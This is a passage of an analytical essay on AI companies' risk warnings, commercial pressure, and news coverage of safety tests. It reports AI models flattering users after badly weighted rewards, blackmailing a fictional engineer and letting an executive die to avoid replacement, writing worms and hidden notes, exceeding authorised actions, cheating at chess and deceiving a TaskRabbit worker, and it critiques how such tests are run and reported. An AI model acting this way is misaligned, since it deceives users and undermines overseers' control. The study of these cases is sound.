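California's frontier AI law of September 2025, which Anthropic endorsed, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is the clearest example against the claim that warnings serve to shut out small competitors, because if they did, the laws Anthropic supports should burden start-ups most. Amodei pointed to smaller developers' exemption from those duties when he answered Sacks. A critic could fairly say that the law mostly requires what the big laboratories already did, and so improves their image while adding little to their burden, but this doesn't show that the law keeps rivals out.

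The politics of late 2026 looked even worse for the companies. *AI 185 preference cascade*, a weekly roundup on the forum LessWrong, noted that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence in the week of Coxon's resignation. Such a ban would hurt the largest developers most, since only they are close enough to attempt superintelligence. Direct Message News reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks in his own prospectus needed more scrutiny before ordinary people's savings were exposed to them.

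Plaintiffs can also use the warnings in court, because a company that has told the public for years that its product may be catastrophic will find it hard to argue that it didn't know. Advocacy organisations are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies "knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm", in Moran's words. California is suing OpenAI on a similar theory, according to a post by Sanders.

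The companies may still have wanted favourable rules. They may have hoped for mild regulation and lost control of the debate. But if this was their strategy, it has not worked in the way critics describe, because it has led to proposed bans, lawsuits and hostile senators.

### Attention and reputation

The distraction theory predicts that talk of extinction crowds out discussion of present harms. That doesn't seem to have happened in the news coverage Allaham and colleagues measured up to late 2024, where stories about societal harms were about seven times as common as stories about existential ones. Politicians' attention could still have shifted, as Kayser-Bril argues, and counting newspaper articles can't rule that out.

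Critics also disagree about what the public is supposedly missing. Jones says it is copyright theft, bias and environmental damage. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* says it is the danger of a financial crash, and faults Sanders for his "flirtations" with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to kill everyone. Yet the same essay notes that Sanders warns about job losses and wants to stop the construction of data centres, so in his case fear of extinction has not displaced other concerns. On LessWrong, *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* argues that the quarrel between people worried about extinction and people worried about existing harms distracts from a deeper conflict between those who want AI to earn more money and those who want it to be more humane.

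It is hard to establish whether the warnings have damaged the industry's reputation. Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular", and NPR noted when Anthropic first filed for its IPO that Americans were wary of AI's effect on daily life. People also dislike AI for other reasons, including concerns about their jobs and electricity bills, so such polls can't show how much of the dislike comes from the warnings. Jones suspects a subtler kind of damage, in which people hear so many alarms that they can't tell whether a new one signals a real catastrophe or an approaching IPO.

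Anthropic tells investors that fear of AI could hurt it. In its prospectus, the company warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" that harm its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports a further warning that the perception that Anthropic's models manipulate people could lead to lawsuits and reputational damage, even if no one is harmed. A prospectus lists almost everything that could go wrong, so these passages prove little on their own, but they are some evidence against the idea that Anthropic regards fear as its best advertisement.

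### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus (Form S-1) on 26 October 2026. Boston 25 News counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus. Hindustan Times reported that the earlier draft Reuters saw had about 80 pages on risks and 48 describing the business.

In the most quoted passage, the company reports that people inside and outside it have raised the concern that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers fail to use proper safeguards, which is more cautious than the headlines. The company is more specific in other passages, where it says that its models can recognise a test, which limits how well it can judge their safety, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

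Outlets disagreed about what Anthropic had admitted. Direct Message News wrote that in testing, the company's models had already attempted to resist shutdown and shown "behavior resembling blackmail". IBTimes UK wrote that the passage was about advanced future systems and did not allege that Claude behaves this way now. Hindustan Times said the models "could" display such behaviour.

In public, Amodei has been blunter than the prospectus. In September 2025 he put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Nolan gives Amodei's range as 10 to 25 percent and calls it the probability that AI destroys humanity, but according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the 25 percent also covers severe misuse and the destabilising of society. The State of AI quotes Hubinger as writing in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The prospectus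 mentions this belief briefly and attributes it to unnamed people.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes extinction risk very seriously, reads Anthropic's filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and accuses the company of "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

The difference between the two versions supports more than one conclusion. If talk of extinction were mainly a pitch to investors, the prospectus would be the natural place to emphasize it, yet Anthropic toned it down there. But someone who suspects exaggeration can reply that the company speaks freely when it risks little and retreats when its directors are legally responsible for what it says. The State of AI argues roughly this, noting that for five years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with almost no consequences for itself.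 Legal risk complicates both arguments. A company can be penalized under securities law for leaving out a known risk, which is a reason to mention extinction, but a flat statement that its product may well kill people would help anyone who later sues, so it also has a reason to be vague. The final wording probably reflects these legal pressures more than anyone's beliefs.

Other parts of the document fit the exaggeration charge better. In a letter to shareholders, the founders describe AI as harnessing "cognition itself", and say that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". This matches Serazio's argument, because it presents the danger as a result of AI's power. Anthropic also presents itself as unusually well placed to handle the risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A reader could easily conclude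 that the danger is a reason to buy the shares.

The prospectus is more awkward for Anthropic on speed. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as getting AI to build better AI, with the claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He notes that the company does not offer to slow down alone. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI in public while boasting of it to investors as a "competitive advantage". On the day of the IPO, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Those statements are hard to reconcile, but the inconsistency suggests recklessness. A company that privately thought the danger was a myth would have no reason other than publicity to make the promise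 sound so firm.

### People who warn without a product to sell

Warnings about AI predate the companies that now repeat them, and many still come from people who would gain nothing from a higher Anthropic share price. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide, indefinite ban on frontier AI research. Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 percent and Soares above 95, according to Arc. If governments followed their advice, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose most of their business. LPE Project objects that the billionaire investor Peter Thiel once funded Yudkowsky's organisation, and authors do earn money from books, but neither fact makes calling for a total ban an effective way to promote AI products.

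For many people, the best reason to think the warnings are insincere is that the companies keep building AI. Coxon wrote in his post that many staff at OpenAI have not fully absorbed the risk. Staff at Anthropic understand it, he wrote, but they expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they think they had better build the technology first. He considers this an arrogant gamble, but it is a coherent reason for a sincere person to keep working.

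Newport offers another explanation in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He thinks the laboratories are ideologically committed to superintelligence and that their claims about it are absurd. On this view, the warnings are sincere but false, and the profit motive explains very little. Newport still wants outsiders to intervene because he doesn't expect people with such beliefs to act reasonably.

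## Does commercial pressure make AI systems more dangerous?

Even if AI company leaders believe their own warnings, as Newport thinks, they may still build dangerous systems in their hurry to sell them. The recklessness charge is that companies racing each other cut safety tests short and train models to do whatever sells, and that the models then misbehave in ways a slower company would have prevented. This charge joins the two framings by treating the company's motive as the cause of the model's dangerous behaviour. The charge therefore needs evidence of the motive, the behaviour and the link between them.

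TIME's reporters, Jan Leike and Jacob Coxon have all made versions of the argument that commercial pressure makes AI systems more dangerous. TIME's reporters made it about Bing's chatbot in 2023, Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024, and Coxon when he left Anthropic. At a Senate hearing on chatbots and children in September 2025, the chairman, Josh Hawley, said profit was the only reason for the harm the witnesses described. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states accuse the company of making false safety claims while rushing from one model release to the next with too little testing. The eight complaints come from the same outside lawyers and share long identical passages, so they did not result from eight separate investigations.

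### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

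The problem began in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

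Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 6, so training favours honesty. But users give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If the developer adds the users' scores at half weight, the totals are 10 for the honest answer and 10.5 for the flattering one, so training now favours flattery even though nobody asked for it.

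OpenAI then tested the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test to compare the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users, and the users with the new version seemed to like it.

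OpenAI released the update because users approved of it, despite the testers' unease. It later called the decision "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, so staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the older version, which took about a day. The company promised to treat faults of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a release, as it already did with some other safety risks.

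### Training error or engagement-seeking?

Reporters who worked from OpenAI's post-mortem mostly described an engineering fault. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* explained, under the subheading "Reward signals clash", that several training adjustments had collided. It was a little more certain than OpenAI that ChatGPT's memory feature had made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI had seen this only in some cases and had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

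Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* used the same post-mortem to blame OpenAI, saying it had not done its homework and had ignored its expert testers. If OpenAI's account is accurate, "ignored" is too strong, because the company considered the testers' comments and decided against them, which is arguably worse than an oversight.

Other writers went further and treated flattery as a way to keep people using the product. TechCrunch reported in an August 2025 headline that experts consider AI sycophancy a "dark pattern", a design trick that benefits the company against the user's interests. Bernard and Hendrix report that the state attorneys general make the same argument in their lawsuits, citing sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users into depending on ChatGPT.

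The post-mortem supports part of this. OpenAI says the measures in its A/B tests include "usage patterns", thumbs-up ratings and direct comparisons between answers. In November 2025 the New York Times reported, citing employees, that people who tried the new version were more likely to come back to it daily. So OpenAI released a model that users liked and, if the Times is right, used more, after its own testers had said something was wrong.

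But neither account shows that anyone at OpenAI set out to make the model flatter people. The company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and a thumbs-up measures whether someone liked an answer, not how long they kept using the model. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that good qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". OpenAI had good reason to prefer that explanation, and no outsider has checked the training data. The quick withdrawal doesn't show what OpenAI intended either, because users were already mocking the model in public and keeping it would have been bad for business.

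The two stories explain different things. The model flattered people because its reward was badly weighted, and it was released to them because OpenAI put users' approval ahead of testers' judgement. The release was a commercial decision, in the ordinary sense that a company gave customers what they seemed to want. OpenAI's account contains much less evidence for the rest of the recklessness charge. It mentions no rival or deadline, and it describes a test that nobody had added to the release process rather than one that managers cut short.

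### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see the danger he was in.

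Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the April update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. The Raines' case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o, which was first released in May 2024. A news story that links his death to the April update would misstate the cause and suggest that OpenAI fixed the problem in four days.

A court can't hold a chatbot liable, so the Raines' lawyers had to trace what ChatGPT wrote to decisions made by people at OpenAI. The family calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", citing features including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy and prompts to keep talking. They say competition with Google and others led OpenAI to build these features to make users emotionally dependent, and that the company knew the features would endanger minors. The Raines are also suing unnamed investors,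 whom they accuse of pressing for an early release.

The legal claims fit the framings quite closely. Strict product liability is close to the engineering-fault account, because a family has to show that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless. Negligence requires carelessness, so the testing, the deadline and the motive become relevant. The Raines claim both. A later case concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes one victim's widow as alleging that ChatGPT "either defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise the threat, and she can sue without knowing which is true.

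Some of the motive evidence in the complaint is weak. The Raines write that the decision to launch led to Adam's death and to a rise in OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion, but investors had many other reasons to value OpenAI more highly in that period. The claim of rushed testing has better support. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressed to hurry their tests of GPT-4o to meet the launch date, which the company disputed. But those tests were for catastrophic risks, so a few more weeks of testing might not have revealed how the model responds to a suicidal teenager over months of conversation.

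OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse" and "improper use" and said its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It also said that Adam had told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act". The same day, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to handle such cases with care and respect. The full chat logs are sealed, so reporters have had to rely on excerpts chosen by one side or the other, though the judge and jury may eventually see the full logs.

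The case is now part of a much larger one. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, combined it with 11 other suits against OpenAI and halted them all until a single judge took over. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The count had reached 33 by 1 December, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), published by The San Francisco Focal, a local news site. That article closely resembles one that KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, ran the same day. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families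 who were still finding out whether the law could hold the developer responsible.

OpenAI says in the California cases that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would put it outside product liability law. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company also told a federal court in Florida in October that ChatGPT can't be considered a product. If the courts agree, families would have to rely more on proving carelessness, and the company's decisions would matter even more.

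Headlines about rulings in these cases can mislead. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The suit accuses OpenAI of putting profit ahead of users' safety. But according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge decided only that the suit did not duplicate another in state court, so he did not rule on the alleged profit motive.

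### A dropped pledge and several pauses

Company conduct in 2026 gives evidence for and against the recklessness charge. The clearest evidence for it is that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor wrote in its headline that Anthropic had eased its restrictions "to avoid slowing development", and Transformer announced "The end of voluntary pauses".

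This is unusually direct evidence because the rule itself mentions competitors, so nobody has to guess at the motive. Anthropic could reply that pausing alone achieves little if a less careful rival takes the lead. That may be true, but Anthropic would still be conceding the main point of the charge, that competition leads a company to continue where it would otherwise have stopped.

Transformer's headline looked premature by the end of the summer. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. Axios reported the two-week pause on 18 August, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

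In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause, saying it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got around an internet restriction on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

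A company that cared only about speed would not have paused training, which is expensive and lets rivals catch up. But the pauses came after something had already gone wrong, so they don't show that the companies had been careful enough beforehand. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families suing OpenAI, accuses the company of a strategy of releasing powerful products and learning from what happens. OpenAI says in its post-mortem on GPT-4o that real-world use helps it find subtle problems that its tests miss, which partly supports the accusation. Some learning from real-world use is unavoidable with any new product, but it is a poor way to discover dangerous abilities such as breaking into other companies' computers.

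The shelved release is also a weaker test of OpenAI's priorities than it looks. Businesses that rent an AI agent don't want it to exceed its instructions, so caution and profit favoured the same decision. They favour different decisions when customers like the fault or when the harm falls on somebody else. Customers liked GPT-4o's flattery, and in April 2025 OpenAI initially went along with them.

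### Two calls to pace the frontier

Staff and executives have both said publicly that the race is too fast. Employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that September. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. The first is the only one Anthropic committed to without waiting for others.

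Many news outlets focused on who agreed with the essay. The Indian agency ANI led with endorsements from Sam Altman, who promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who posted "Dario is right". Days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models. Opinion writers were more suspicious, and a Mint columnist asked whether such appeals were manipulative.

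The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown that applied to everyone would preserve the leading companies' positions. Yet a sincere chief executive would make much the same proposal if all the companies preferred a slower race but each expected to lose business by slowing down alone. Readers therefore can't tell from the essay whether its author is sincere. A costly step taken alone would be better evidence, and inviting evaluators in costs much less than delaying a model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared.

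The employees' letter is harder to dismiss as marketing, because staff who own shares could lose money from a slowdown, and they gain less than their employers from a reputation for responsibility. But they know their own laboratories better than others, and a belief that everyone is moving too fast doesn't show that commercial pressure caused any particular failure.

### Would a careful owner have the same trouble?

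Some misbehaviour would probably occur whoever owned the model. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they train a model on something they can measure, and the model may learn to score well without doing what they intended. In 2016 OpenAI, then a nonprofit with nothing to sell, trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race.

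Flattery can arise in the same way. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, found flattery in five AI assistants from several developers, and found that people comparing answers sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. A charity that trained its chatbot on people's ratings would run into this problem even if it didn't want to maximise screen time.

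This weakens the claim that greed is the root of the danger, but the charge of recklessness mostly still holds. Imperfect training explains why faults keep appearing, but not why one company tests for a known fault and another doesn't, or why managers release a model that their testers distrust. Arvind Narayanan's comparison of Bing with the better-behaved ChatGPT also applies here. A public laboratory might cut corners too if its government feared that another country would develop the technology first, so removing the profit motive would not necessarily end the race.

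OpenAI is well placed to measure how much customer feedback contributed to the GPT-4o episode. Its post-mortem gives only an "early assessment" that the combined changes tipped the model into sycophancy. OpenAI could repeat the training with every change except the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, ask both versions the same few thousand questions, and publish how often each one flatters the user.

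## What happens to a safety test on its way to a headline?

If OpenAI published how often each version of GPT-4o flatters its users, most people would learn the result from a headline. A headline can fit the behaviour and perhaps one number, but rarely the test conditions needed to interpret that number. The best-known example is a test from May 2025 in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 wrote blackmail threats to a fictional engineer.

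### What Anthropic reported

A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests, published when the model is released. Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a 120-page card that described the blackmail test in three paragraphs.

The testers asked the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to planted emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

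When Opus 4 had milder options, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, it strongly preferred them. The testers therefore designed a scenario in which it could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Even when the emails in the scenario said that the new system was more capable and shared Opus 4's values, the model threatened to reveal the engineer's affair in 84 percent of runs. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic did not say how much higher. Earlier Claude models also made the threat, but less often.

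Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit". That description and the 84 percent figure can both be true if "rare" means that few situations produce the behaviour, and 84 percent is how often it occurs in one of them, but Anthropic didn't explain this. A reporter could quote either statement accurately and give readers a very different impression depending on which one they chose.

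Anthropic concluded that the model had no coherent hidden goals and that the findings did not amount to a major new risk. The company had an interest in this conclusion because it was launching the model that day. Its main evidence was that the model nearly always acted openly. Across dozens of variants of the tasks, every attempt at self-preservation that reviewers saw was obvious to anyone reading the transcript.

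### The first reports

The early coverage reported more of the test's conditions than its reputation suggests. TechCrunch covered the test on the day of the release, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's New AI Model Turns To Blackmail* reproduces much of its article. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) and a report by Fortune (2025) soon followed. All four outlets told readers that the company or the emails were fictional, but they differed in which other conditions they reported.

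| Source | How often the model made the threat | Options the testers left | Mentions the instruction about long-term consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card | 84% of runs if the new system shared its values | Blackmail or acceptance | Yes |
| TechCrunch, on Slashdot | 84%, with the same condition | Blackmail as "the last resort" | Yes |
| BBC | "Often" | Blackmail or acceptance | Yes |
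| Fortune | "In most of these scenarios" | Blackmail or acceptance | Yes |
| Axios | "On multiple occasions" | Not mentioned | No |

Axios left out the most. It also told readers that the model "did start with less drastic efforts", and TechCrunch wrote that Opus 4 tried ethical means before it turned to blackmail. The model did generally prefer to do so, but according to Anthropic, the scenario that produced the 84 percent figure had no milder option that could help. Both outlets mistakenly presented a forced choice as a sequence in which the model pleaded, failed and then made threats.

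Axios also quoted Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model and advised Anthropic against releasing it. Apollo had seen that version try to write self-propagating worms and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. In the card, Apollo added in the same sentence that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, but Axios ended the quotation before that clause.

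Headlines left out more about the tests than the articles did. The BBC's headline could describe an event in an ordinary office. Semafor avoided this by including "in simulations" in its headline, *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025). PC Gamer put the 84 percent figure in its headline without the condition, then said further down that the figure "requires context". Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened by saying the model has the ability to blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it", which attributes a feeling to the system as well as an ability.

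Shibu's (2025) headline in Entrepreneur, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, went furthest by turning the test into a prediction and putting the reader in the place of the fictional engineer. The line beneath it correctly described a choice between blackmail and deactivation, so the writer or editor knew about this condition and still left it out of the headline.

Sceptical readers also missed details. Commenters on Slashdot called the blackmail test "essentially faked" and joked that the model's will to live came from Anthropic's marketing team. One quoted the card as proof that the testers had told the model to pursue its goal "at any cost". That sentence is in the card, but it describes Apollo's separate tests.

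Five days after the release, Goldman (2025) worried in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that such coverage would punish Anthropic for being open. Some social media users had already said that the results made them distrust the company. Goldman pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. A company that saw frightening test results as free advertising would hurry to publish them.

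### Sixteen models and a bigger number

In June 2025 Anthropic published a follow-up study that placed 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. According to Fox 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, the models had harmless business goals, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and then faced situations in which they could reach the goal only by breaking rules or harming someone. Anthropic called the resulting behaviour "agentic misalignment".

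Fortune (2025) and VentureBeat reported the same blackmail rates for five of the models:

| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

(NDTV listed Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 95 percent, instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash.) The study made it much harder to treat the blackmail as peculiar to one company's model. But the test was Anthropic's own, and a company whose model has just made bad headlines has an interest in showing that its competitors' models behave the same way.

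The Decoder explained that the 96 percent figure came from a different, text-only version of the test, so the rise from 84 percent doesn't mean that Opus 4 got worse in a month. Later coverage mostly cites 96 percent instead of 84.

In another scenario, which the researchers deliberately made extreme, the models could cause an executive's death by cancelling an emergency alert. This led to a new set of headlines. In July the legal scholar Peter Salib's headline, *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025), again put the reader in the victim's place, though the line below it mentioned the simulations. In February 2026 a video of Anthropic's UK policy chief, Daisy McGregor, speaking at a conference the previous year resurfaced on social media, where a widely followed account presented it as breaking news. NDTV reported that she had answered yes when asked whether Claude was ready to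 kill. She was presumably talking about the emergency-alert scenario.

The meaning of the percentage also changed. Smith, in *Anthropic Study*, an article that its website labels as AI-generated, said that "96% of AI models" chose blackmail, but the figure was the share of runs in which one model did so. The study had 16 models, so 96 percent of them is not a possible result, since 15 would be about 94 percent and 16 would be 100 percent.

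### The drone that killed nobody

Reporters have also covered a test that, unlike the blackmail test, never took place. The story came from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The society published a summary of the talk and asked in the heading whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was already here.

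According to the summary, the Air Force had simulated a drone that was trained with rewards for destroying missile sites, though a human operator could forbid each strike. The drone killed the operator because the operator was blocking its strikes. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give orders.

In early June, news sites around the world repeated the story. Vice reported in its headline that an AI drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulated test. An Air Force spokeswoman denied that anyone had run such a simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The society added his correction to its summary, and Vice rewrote its headline to focus on the admission.

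Most reporters had accurately repeated the published summary, which was already wrong. But they could have asked the Air Force when it ran the simulation and with what software before they printed the story. Hamilton said nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He had a point, since OpenAI's boat-racing program also did something its designers had not intended. Still, whoever invents a thought experiment decides what the machine does, so the story isn't evidence of how any real system behaves.

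### A perfect score

Anthropic kept running tests of this kind on its newer models. By August 2025, these tests had their own section in the company's *System Card Addendum* for Claude Opus 4.1. In May 2026, the company announced that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation. According to its *Teaching Claude why*, these models never blackmail anyone in the test.

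Anthropic said it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. The Next Web (2026) described the remedy, a new set of training stories in which fictional AI characters in similar predicaments refuse to do harm and explain why. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reported that the problem was now considered solved. Its full headline included the phrase "why Claude blackmailed software developers", which wrongly implied that real developers had received the threats.

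The perfect score is less reassuring than it sounds. Willison (2025), a blog by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes the system card for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic did not publish full results for these scenarios because it did not trust them to represent real situations of that kind. The model had often said that it was in a test, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognised the test when it did not say so. Later models may have learned not to blackmail people, or they may have learned to recognise this particular test. If the 84 percent should be dismissed because the test was contrived, so should the zero.

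In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's researchers ran new simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic (2026) describes the project as an active search for serious agentic misalignment under controlled conditions.

### What critics said about the science

The most detailed criticism of such tests came from inside the UK AI Security Institute, which later evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) think that researchers studying AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) are repeating the mistakes of psychologists who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

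The psychologists who tried to teach chimpanzees sign language were excited when one of them, Washoe, first saw a swan and made the signs for "water" and "bird". They wrote down the most impressive moments but did not count how often the animals produced meaningless sequences. Another psychologist, Herb Terrace, eventually recorded every exchange between a chimp called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim mostly repeated signs until he got a treat. Funding for the research soon disappeared.

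Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about anecdotes applies to a famous story about GPT-4. According to OpenAI's system card, the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and pretended to be blind. The New York Times later repeated the story in an article on how AI could destroy humanity. People less often mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself. The full transcript isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

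Summerfield and colleagues' second complaint is that many studies lack a control condition, a version of the test that changes one thing to show what caused the behaviour. Some studies count every departure from perfect obedience as a warning sign, although a model can also depart from its instructions by mistake. In a study of AI models playing chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of cheating. But the study also classed some unexpected moves as hacks, when the model may just have played badly.

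They also think that much of the alarm comes from the scenario used in the test. Nobody worries if a model wavers after researchers tell it to recommend one dessert and then say another is better. But when the conflicting instructions are about shutting down, people take the same wavering as evidence that the model resists human control.

Some of these objections apply to the blackmail test. Summerfield and colleagues note that the researchers in the follow-up study had closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They conclude that we can learn little from the result about how often a model would resort to blackmail in a less contrived situation. In the original test, Anthropic did make comparisons by varying the replacement system's values and testing older models. But its account gave no rate for a version in which nobody planned to replace the model.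 If Opus 4 had also written threats in that version, self-preservation would be the wrong explanation.

Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to mental language. Researchers wrote that models "understand that they are scheming" or are "willing" to do harm, when what they had observed was text. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly, they argue, has not revealed a wish to break anyone's legs. Ordinary grammar makes such language hard to avoid. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that even a verb like "says" invites readers to imagine a speaker with intentions. (How far this wording changes readers' opinions is a question for experiments.)

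### What a staged test can show

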